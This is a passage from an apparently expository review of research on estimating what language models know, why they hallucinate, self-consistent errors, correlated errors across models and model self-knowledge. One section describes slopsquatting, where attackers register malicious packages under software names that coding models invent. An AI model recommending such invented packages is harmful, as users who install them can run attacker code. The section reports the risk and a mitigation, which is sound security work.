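| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. Their theorem and disease results don't fit this range well. They also counted a wider class of mathematical results (laws, lemmas and so on) and a narrower class of diseases, for a total of 36 ratios of expressed to estimated knowledge. Only 14 of these are between 20% and 50%, and 21 are higher. The ratios in the paper's other experiments are lower, mostly between 10% and 31%.

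### How far the formula can reach

Li and colleagues tested the estimates by using a half, a third or a quarter of the responses to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions were close, which is good evidence that the method works for $t$ up to 3. But the totals in the table use $t=100$. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that the smoothed formula is reliable for $t$ up to some multiple of $\ln n$, where $n$ is the sample size, and that no method is reliable for much larger $t$ on every distribution. The multiple depends on how much error is acceptable, but $\ln n$ is only about 13 for 600,000 names.

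At $t=100$ the estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in the counts. With $k=8$, which Li and colleagues used for most models, the eight weights are about 7.7, −26.4, 52.4, −65.2, 52.0, −25.9, 7.4 and −0.9. If a single theorem had appeared three times instead of four, the estimate would rise by 52.4 + 65.2, or about 118. That is more than the 81 unseen theorems estimated for Claude and nearly as large as GPT-4o's lead of 125 over GPT-3.5, which Li and colleagues present as a case where counting unseen knowledge corrects the ranking.

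This sensitivity probably explains some contradictions in the results. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical results of all kinds, including theorems. For Mistral 7B, they are 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases in total.

Li and colleagues chose $t=100$ because the estimates had nearly stopped growing by $t=80$. The formula levels off whatever the data, because as $t$ grows, its weights for $k=8$ approach the fixed values 8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1. The levelling is therefore not evidence that the model was running out of theorems.

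### Variety or knowledge?

The totals are very unlikely to measure knowledge, because a Llama model with 3 billion parameters would then know more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading commercial models of early 2025.

Part of the explanation could be that Claude received fewer requests. Li (2025), in slides for a talk about the paper, repeats the figure of 30,000, but counts in the paper's appendix suggest a lower number for Claude. Gemini named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times and DeepSeek named it 29,999 times, so both evidently included it in almost every list. Claude named three theorems exactly 4,994 times each, which suggests about 5,000 lists. If it had produced 30,000 lists, they would have averaged only about three valid names each. The eight diseases Claude named most often each appeared between 1,086 and 1,088 times, which suggests about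 1,090 disease lists rather than 3,000.

The unequal numbers can't account for most of the gap, though they do make the comparison unfair. DeepSeek's estimated total is only 241, even though it apparently received all 30,000 requests. Judging by the frequencies in the appendix, Mistral 7B produced 1,313 different mathematical results in about 17,000 valid names, while Claude produced only 147 in about 92,000. Claude's total is low mainly because it gave nearly the same list every time, perhaps as a result of training that concentrated probability on a few answers.

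The totals also depend on the request and the sampling settings. They rose when Li and colleagues gave clearer instructions, asked for longer lists, raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1 or stopped discarding unlikely tokens, although none of these changes adds a theorem to a model's parameters. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked models what job they might dream of having and used the same formula as a "diversity measure". That question has no right answers, but the paper describes the share of answers seen, about 23% for most models, as the fraction of "internal knowledge" expressed.

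The estimate is therefore better understood as a forecast of how many different valid names would appear if the same request were repeated 100 times as often. The forecast is rough because names in the same list aren't independent. For example, a model that has just named Fermat's last theorem is unlikely to name it again, and may go on to another result in number theory. Orlitsky and colleagues extend their guarantees to samples that are sets of items, but only if each item enters the set independently of the others.

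A valid name is also weak evidence of knowledge. The checking step accepted "List of Theorems", the title of a Wikipedia page, 574 times in Mistral 7B's output. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name differs from understanding it.

To support a claim about knowledge, a researcher would need to send every model the same number of requests and vary the wording, perhaps asking for theorems by field, century or mathematician. If the totals kept rising with each new kind of request, the original lists had missed theorems the model could produce. The researcher should also ask directly about theorems that never appeared, which would avoid the need to extrapolate. The reference sources that Li and colleagues used contain 2,558 entries with "theorem" in the name. Asking a model to state each one 20 times, with some invented theorems as controls, would take little more than 51,000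 queries. If Claude could state 1,500 of them, its estimated total of 201 would be a poor guide to what it knew.

*KnowledgeBerg*, by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, similarly tests how well models cover sets whose members are known in advance. The benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice questions in 17 languages. Some questions also require reasoning about the sets, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model doesn't know one of the members.

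### Facts that appear once in the training data

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies Good–Turing estimation to a model's training text rather than to its answers. Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and a fifth of these statements are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about a fifth of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays don't appear in the training text. The model has had no chance to learn those dates, so if it states birthdays for such people as often as the source does, it will get nearly all of them wrong.

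Let $N$ be the number of training examples, each consisting of a question and a response. The *singleton rate*, $sr$, is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by $N$. Responses of "I don't know" don't count as answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the share of the model's responses that are wrong satisfies

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ sr-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

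Here $m$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with $N$ accounts for chance variation in which facts appear in the data. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own responses to which the model gives a probability above $1/m$ and the same share for responses in the training distribution.

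With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, at least 19% of responses about birthdays would be wrong. With a million examples the bound falls to 8%, and with 100,000 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is also negative for yes/no questions, since $m=1$ makes the second term 2.

The theorem uses the once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. It doesn't imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data, including those it saw once, and guesses at random about the rest. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate.

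The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If 200 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear ten times each, there are 1,000 examples and the singleton rate is 20%, although 71% of the people (200 of 280) appear only once. The error rate likewise gives more weight to questions that come up more often.

The proof assumes that the facts have no pattern, so that learning some birthdays doesn't help a model predict others. This assumption fits founding years less well, because a model can often place an institution in the right decade. The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that people ask about facts in the same proportions as those facts appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic, but expect error rates to be even higher when it fails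 or when the data contain falsehoods.

How well the bound applies to the models people use depends mostly on their calibration. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its calibration error $\delta$ is large. The bound therefore applies most directly to base models, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated on short answers. Further training can teach a model to decline, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing over declining.

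The bound is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether a model knows when the last keeper left a particular lighthouse. It also applies equally to errors that vary and errors that repeat. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Repeating the question exposed the guessing. If the model had given the same wrong date each time, its error rate would have been the same, but its agreement would have been 100%.

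## Wrong answers that recur in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its samples look just like those for a fact it knows. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a *self-consistent error* and measure how often models make such errors and whether existing methods can detect them.

For each question, they took the model's greedy answer (temperature zero). If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and used bidirectional entailment to compare the meanings of all 16. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing and inconsistent otherwise.

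A model that passes this test by giving the same answer in all 15 samples could still give other answers up to 18% of the time (the 95% upper bound). The low temperature also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose 1987 is the wrong year for the lighthouse. In the simplified example, all 15 answers would be 1987 about 4% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but almost never at a temperature of 1.

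Tan and colleagues counted scattered and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain. But unanimous answers can still become more reliable, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions:

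| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every sample | 400 | 700 |
| Right, with some variation | 200 | 150 |
| Scattered errors | 350 | 100 |
| Self-consistent errors | 50 | 50 |
| Self-consistent share of all errors | 13% | 33% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 11% | 7% |

Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the trend, because a larger model is more likely to know the true answers to the affected questions and repeat them. A manual check of 300 grades found only one mistake, but the check mainly tested the grader, not the key.

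### Why detectors miss them

To compare the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues built one test set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all scattered. The sets matched in their number of errors and their number of right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Scattered errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
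| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Internal classifier, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Internal classifier, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample has the same meaning, discrete semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. A right answer can tie with that but can't score lower, and a tie counts as half a success. If 20% of the right answers vary a little, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. (A fresh batch of samples or a grouping mistake could push it slightly above 0.5.)

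The other rows are more informative because their methods don't depend on agreement between samples. These methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors resemble right answers in other ways besides being repeated. The internal classifiers still did much better than chance. A model's activations evidently carry some information about its errors that is missing from its samples, although training a classifier to use that information requires questions with known answers.

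### Where repeated errors come from

A model may repeat a wrong answer in every sample because it learned a misconception that is common in its training data. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, persisted when the prompt was changed, while most errors on a medical test did not. This is consistent with models having learned the misconceptions, but nobody traced the individual errors to training text.

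Another possible cause is confusion with something better known. The fame of BMW's B58 engine could well explain why Gemma 2 9B usually named BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, but *Inside-Out* did not test this. A proper test would compare obscure names that have a famous namesake with equally obscure names that don't.

A model may also have a default guess for questions it cannot answer. In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) asked 26 models, all now old, 3,000 unanswerable questions. Some were about future events, such as a country's medal count at the 2028 Olympics or later, and others were about invented people. When a model gave an answer, the researchers put it in 20 multiple-choice questions, each with three alternatives and an "unsure" option, and counted how often the model chose it again. Larger models were more consistent in their wrong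 answers. Models that were consistent when right tended to be consistent when wrong, with a correlation of about 0.8.

Models therefore do have default guesses, and a model can repeat a falsehood that was not in its training data. But choosing an earlier answer from a list is easier than producing it again, so the experiment may overstate how often these guesses would recur in ordinary samples.

Post-training could narrow a model's range of guesses to a single one. This would fit Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that preference training made Mistral 7B much more overconfident. Post-training can also reduce wrong answers, since Zheng and colleagues found that tuned models could be better at declining unanswerable questions. To measure the net effect, a researcher would have to count self-consistent errors on the same factual questions before and after post-training.

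Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions and biases from later training as causes, but they tested neither. Of these explanations, default guessing has the most direct evidence, but that evidence doesn't show what share of self-consistent errors default guessing accounts for.

### Invented software packages

Repeated errors can create a security risk in programming. Models that write code sometimes tell users to install a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to follow the model's advice, a tactic known as *slopsquatting*. This works only if the same name comes up again.

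Spracklen and colleagues documented the problem in a 2025 study of 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Churilov (2026) reports in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that the samples contained 205,474 different invented names, and that 81% of these names each appeared in only one model's output. Spracklen and colleagues also examined how often names recurred when they repeated a prompt.

Churilov gave the same collection of prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results show that false names recur across models and prompts, but not how often one would return if a user repeated a request. A name that several companies' models suggest may be more valuable to an attacker than one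 that a single model repeats.

The list also shows that a right answer can easily be mistaken for a shared error. An earlier version had 127 names, but 26 of them turned out to be correct. Churilov had counted some Python import names as invented packages. A package's import name can differ from the name used to install it (opencv-python, for example, is imported as "cv2"). When several models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key is worth checking.

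Looking up a package name before installing it will catch a name that nobody has registered, but not one that an attacker has already registered. Only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, but the models suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

### Changing the wording

Repeated sampling keeps the question fixed, so it can't detect an answer that depends on the wording. Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompts for 16 older models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the set, they shuffled the answer options, reordered the examples in the prompt or paraphrased the text.

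On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama-2-13B-Chat answered about 35% of questions correctly, and its accuracy typically varied by less than half a point between prompts. Yet it changed its answer to 61% of the questions at least once. When asked how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, the base version of Llama-3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The tuned version wrongly chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy.

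The researchers then tested whether four common error detectors respond to correctness or to consistency. For each model, they averaged each detector's scores separately for right and wrong answers, then checked whether the two averages differed systematically across the 16 models. They did the same for answers that stayed stable across prompts and answers that changed. Four detectors and three question sets gave 12 comparisons of each kind.

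Stable and changeable answers differed significantly in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while right and wrong answers differed significantly in six. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors distinguished stable answers from changeable ones, but none showed a significant difference between right and wrong answers. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors find consistency rather than correctness. That fits the TruthfulQA results well but is too strong for the other two sets, where right and wrong answers also differed significantly in six of eight comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that significance tests on averages don't show how well a detector would sort individual answers.

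Some answers that look stable under repeated sampling can change when the prompt changes. Ding asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions 50 times each with the options in their original order, and again in two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in content across orders for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Part of the agreement between samples therefore came from the positions of the options, which would not affect an open question such as the one about the lighthouse.

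Many errors recurred even when the prompts were worded differently. The students in Ding's main study wrote their own prompts, and an average of 2.5 students per condition asked each question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong with at least 80% agreement for every student who asked. A few of these questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.

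With a budget of 20 samples, it may therefore be better to ask about the lighthouse in four ways, five times each, than to use one wording throughout. If the answer changes with the wording, the researcher has found a weakness that repeating one question would have missed. An answer that stays the same across all four wordings could still be wrong, for example because the model learned it from a misprint in a guidebook.

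### Related questions and misleading context

A model that knows a fact might also be expected to know related ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used this idea to predict which answers would withstand misleading information. (Haoming Xu, the lead author, is not the Xu of the study on teaching models to search.)

Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 samples, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when researchers added misleading context. In one example, the model named Marcelo Viana in every sample as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when supposed other agents in the conversation favoured that answer.

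To predict which answers would hold, the researchers built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions. Their score for a fact is

$$S=\hat p_*\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat p_*$ is the share of correct samples for the main question, and $\hat p_i$ is the share for the $i$th of $m$ related questions. If the model always answers the main question correctly and gets two related questions right in 90% and 40% of samples, the score is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}$, or 0.6. If the share for any related question is zero, the score is zero.

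The main experiment used only facts that four models had answered correctly in every sample, so the usual agreement score was the same for all of them. Under pressure from simulated peers, accuracy fell by 23% to 29% on roughly the third of facts that scored lowest on a different measure, and by 11% to 19% on a group of the same size that scored highest. These drops are much smaller than in the first experiment, so the result depends heavily on the kind and amount of misleading context. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped, reducing Qwen3-30B's loss on the low-scoring facts from 29% to 16%.

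The score therefore adds information that repeated sampling lacks, but it doesn't show whether an unchecked answer is true. It needs correct answers to all the related questions, and Xu and colleagues tested only repeated answers that were right. Giving way to misleading context is also weak evidence that a model never knew the fact, because a person who knows a date may still defer to several colleagues who confidently give another one.

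The obvious next experiment is to apply the same pressure to self-consistent errors. If the model abandoned these errors much sooner than right answers, misleading context could help identify them without an answer key. But a falsehood that fits well with everything else the model has learned might be just as stable as a truth. Izzard and colleagues found a related problem in their nutrition data. When they asked a model to repair contradictory figures, it tended to make them consistent rather than accurate.

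### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's could remove many of these errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first model gives the same answer in every sample to each of 1,000 questions, and 900 of its answers are right and 100 are wrong. The second model gives 10 of the same wrong answers and 765 of the same right ones. It misses the other 135 right answers because it lacks some of the first model's knowledge. If the researcher keeps only the 775 answers on which the models agree, 1.3% are wrong, compared with 10% before. If the second model repeated half of the wrong answers, the error rate would fall only to about 6%.

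Other studies seem to find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

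The two measures use different denominators. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's errors, including those on questions the other model got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model gets 20 of those questions wrong, 10 of them with the same wrong answer as the first. The overlap is 10% by the first measure and 50% by the second. Multiple-choice questions also raise the overlap because they offer few wrong options.

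So neither figure is a general estimate of how often a second model will help. The 9.6% comes from one pair of models, and the second was five times as large as the first, so it could probably answer many of the questions correctly. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found results closer to those of Kim and colleagues. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 10 out of 14 times (71%). The expected rate was 38%, based on how often each model chose each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer 6 out of 12 times (50%), which could be due to chance.

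The second model doesn't have to answer the question itself. Tan and colleagues had it read the first model's answer and trained a classifier on the second model's activations. On self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on SciQ, a classifier using Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter second model raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model. With Llama-3.1-70B the combined score was 0.879, but Llama's activations alone reached 0.874, so most of the improvement came from using a larger model rather than from combining the two.

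Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a method that needs no training. It uses a second model to measure how improbable the words of the first model's answer are. This could flag a confident error, but only if the second model assigns that error a low probability.

### Polling several models

Adding more votes does not correct shared errors. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on yes/no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They drew 25 answers per question from each model and compared the majority vote with the average accuracy of a single answer. On 100 factual questions at a temperature of 1, the vote raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80%, raised another's by two points and left the other three almost unchanged. Pooling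 the five models' answers, 125 per question, did not consistently improve accuracy across the question sets either.

On 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the accuracy of voting was as low as 5.7%, although random guessing would have scored about 50%. The exam's creators selected questions that leading models had failed, which helps explain the low score. The result shows how badly voting can do on such questions, but it is little evidence of how voting does on ordinary ones. The experiment also tested only whether voting improves accuracy, not whether answers with more agreement are more often right.

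The researchers tried the *surprisingly popular* algorithm, which is designed for cases in which the majority is wrong. Everyone answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but the average prediction is that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the answers, more than the predicted 8%, so the algorithm correctly chooses it (the capital is Harrisburg). The method relies on a minority who know the answer and expect most people to get it wrong. The models lacked such a minority. On the expert questions, the opposite of the algorithm's choice was right 80% of the time.

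Models can agree even on questions that have no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed much more often than they would from their general preferences for particular letters alone, with correlations of up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this to shared biases, but a simpler possibility is that both models sometimes pick a letter that appears in the string.

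Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a second model can help. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, and they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%. Cutting one model's error rate from 20% to about 15% has the same effect, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. A second model from another company is therefore not worth having if it is much less accurate.

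The researchers found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using internal classifiers to read each model's judgement. Pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also detect some shared errors without an answer key, by asking both models about two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, the models must share an error. For the lighthouse, one could ask whether the last keeper left before 1988, and separately whether the keeper left in 1988 or later.

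The check detects only contradictions. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the data. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, and those responses look the same as correct ones without the answer key.

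## Whether the model itself knows what its samples show

After 20 conversations about the lighthouse, the experimenter knows how much the answers vary. The model never processes those answers together, but some trace of its uncertainty might still be present in every conversation.

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, argue that a model's inconsistency is an "unknown unknown" to the model itself. They asked several models, all now old, for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings per person and a temperature at or near zero. GPT-4's dates were right 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers agreed. But the prompts asked only for a date in a fixed format, with no room to express doubt, so a model that was fully aware of its uncertainty could have given the same dates.

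### Four levels of self-knowledge

Self-knowledge covers several abilities, and researchers can test them separately:

1. *Signal.* Something inside the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't.
2. *Action.* The model's choices depend on that difference. For example, it passes on the questions it would get wrong.
3. *Report.* The model can put its uncertainty into words, by stating an accurate confidence or by naming the answers it might give.
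4. *Privileged access.* The model predicts its own answers better than an outsider with the same evidence could.

The fourth level matters because a model can correctly estimate its chance of being right without using any information about itself. Anyone can guess that few people know when the last keeper left a minor lighthouse. A model that puts its chance of answering that question correctly at 20% may be relying only on how obscure the question is.

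A model can also reach a higher level without reaching the lower ones. It might describe its uncertainty accurately by judging how obscure the question is, or act on a signal it can't describe.

### Predicting the correct share

Kadavath and colleagues developed two measures that later work builds on, and tested them on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. One is *P(True)*, the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a question with its own answer and the options "True" and "False". For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. The scores were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

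The model was considerably better at judging short answers when the prompt also showed it several of its own samples. This helps in practice, but it gives the model the same evidence the experimenter has, so the result doesn't show what the model could tell without the samples. P(True) also doesn't require the model to recognise the answer as its own. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model usually has no way to tell its own text from someone else's.

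The second measure, *P(IK)*, short for "I know", comes before any answer. The researchers drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, they made 20 training examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict the labels. If the network predicts a probability $p$ of "I know", its average penalty on this question is

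$$-\tfrac{20}{30}\ln p-\tfrac{10}{30}\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is smallest when $p$ is 2/3, the correct share, so the training teaches the model to predict the result of sampling without drawing any samples.

The table shows how well P(IK) separated the questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of its samples from the rest. The second version was trained on the first four kinds of question.

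| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to stories, and its calibration on new kinds of questions was often bad.

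P(IK) also depends on the information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the score rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The increase is appropriate because the model could now read the answer, but it means P(IK) estimates whether the model will answer correctly in this conversation, not whether its parameters contain the fact.

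Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text to find out whether P(IK) reflects a particular model's knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second model's was 0.409. On questions that only the second got right, the averages were 0.408 and 0.477. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it got right, but by just 5 to 7 percentage points. P(IK) probably reflects mostly how hard a question is for models in general.

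### A signal that researchers can read

Training the whole network could create an ability that the original model lacked. A simpler test trains only a small classifier on the original model's activations.

Aijaz and colleagues did this with three of the models from their study of facts about Arab culture. For each model they took 5,000 facts, half known and half unknown, and recorded the activations after the model had read the question but before it began to answer. The classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length gave an AUROC of at most 0.58 and subject popularity at most 0.60, so neither explains the result.

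The test was easier than a real application would be, because the researchers left out weakly known facts, and the only unknown facts they used were ones the model had got wrong in all eight samples. Even so, these models clearly contain a signal related to whether they will recall a fact.

The model need not use that signal. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations,

$$s=w\cdot h+b$$

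where $h$ is the list of activations and the researchers' labelled examples determine the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The model contains $h$ but has no copy of $w$. For the signal to affect what the model writes, its later layers would have to respond to the same pattern, for example by making "I don't know" more likely when $s$ is low. Nothing guarantees that they do. A tree's rings record its age, but the tree doesn't use them to work out how old it is.

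One way to check is to alter the activations so that $s$ falls and see whether the model declines more often. Another is to give the model a choice where using the signal would help it.

### Choosing which questions to delegate

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on the forum LessWrong, describes such a choice. In its Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions as a baseline. It then sees the questions again and, without having to describe its confidence, either answers each one or passes it to a teammate. The goal is to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt includes the teammate's earlier results so the model can judge how good the teammate is.

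Of the 11 models, all at least a generation old, eight raised their accuracy on GPQA by delegating, but only two did so on SimpleQA. The difference seemed to come largely from the question format. Several of the models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded when the researchers made it multiple choice, and most models did worse on GPQA when its questions were changed to short-answer.

Accuracy is a crude measure here, because a model can sense its uncertainty well and still delegate too much or too little. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had been right in the baseline. The highest correlation for any model and question set was 0.32. An invented example with 100 questions shows what that means:

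| | Right in baseline | Wrong in baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 33 | 17 |
| Model delegates | 17 | 33 |

With these equal totals, the correlation is $(33\times33-17\times17)/(50\times50)$, or 0.32. The model makes the right choice 66 times out of 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Most models had significant correlations, and on this measure they did about as well with short answers as with multiple choice.

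A model could achieve some of this by detecting that a question looks hard. After controlling for cues such as question length, the researchers still found a significant effect for five models on all four question sets. They acknowledge that other cues could remain.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) compares models' choices in the game with the confidence they state when asked. For most models, the choices followed the entropy of the model's baseline answers more closely than stated confidence did, while stated confidence more closely followed the visible signs of difficulty. An experimenter would estimate this entropy by sampling, so these models acted, to a limited extent, on the information that their samples would have revealed.

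### Describing the possible answers

A percentage leaves out which other answers a model might give. A model that fully understood its uncertainty about the lighthouse could reply that the year is probably 1987 but might be 1989 or 1985. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write such summaries of their own possible answers.

They needed a way to compare a summary with a set of samples, and their score, called SelfReflect, does this with a fill-in-the-blank task:

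1. Draw 50 answers from the model, and obtain a summary from it.
2. Draw a new answer and hide one word, as in "The last keeper left in ____."
3. Ask a second model, the judge, to predict the hidden word from the summary. Then ask it to predict the same word from the 50 answers.
4. Measure how far the judge's two sets of probabilities differ, and average over many hidden words, answers and questions.

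If $q$ is the question, $s$ the summary, $a_{1:50}$ the samples, $b_i$ the hidden word and $b_{-i}$ the rest of the new answer, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[W\bigl(p_J(b_i\mid q,s,b_{-i}),\;p_J(b_i\mid q,a_{1:50},b_{-i})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $p_J$ is the judge's set of probabilities and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move to turn one set into the other. Lower scores are better. The summary "1987" would score badly on the lighthouse question because it would make the judge almost certain of a year that appears in only 11 of 18 answers. A summary that added 1066 as a possibility would also score worse.

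The score seems to work. It was higher for a good summary than for one that left out some possibilities on 94.2% of questions, while asking a language model to rate the summaries did no better than chance. It also agreed with the majority of human raters nearly as well as individual raters agreed with each other.

Kirchhof and colleagues then compared four ways of getting a summary, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions. The simplest was to use the model's answer at a temperature of zero as the summary. For the other three, they asked the model directly to summarise all the possible answers, told it to reason about the possibilities first, or gave it samples of its own answers to summarise. The table gives scores, multiplied by 1,000, for five of the 20 models.

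| Model | Single answer | Asked directly | Told to reason | Shown 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B, a reasoning model | 96 | 105 | – | 90 |

(QwQ reasons before it writes any summary, so it has no separate score for being told to.)

Asking a model directly to describe its answers usually produced a worse description than one plain answer did. Reasoning usually made the description even worse. Only three small models improved on their single answers by reasoning, and none by more than 2 points. The models could summarise their samples well enough when given them. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 when given its samples, and people who summarised the same samples scored 90.

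A single answer is hard to beat because it is the ideal summary whenever the samples all agree, as they did on half of the questions for Qwen2.5 72B. That model's reasoned summaries erred mainly by expressing too much doubt. On 36% of questions, the summary offered several answers although the samples contained only one. The model was listing answers that someone might give rather than those it would give itself.

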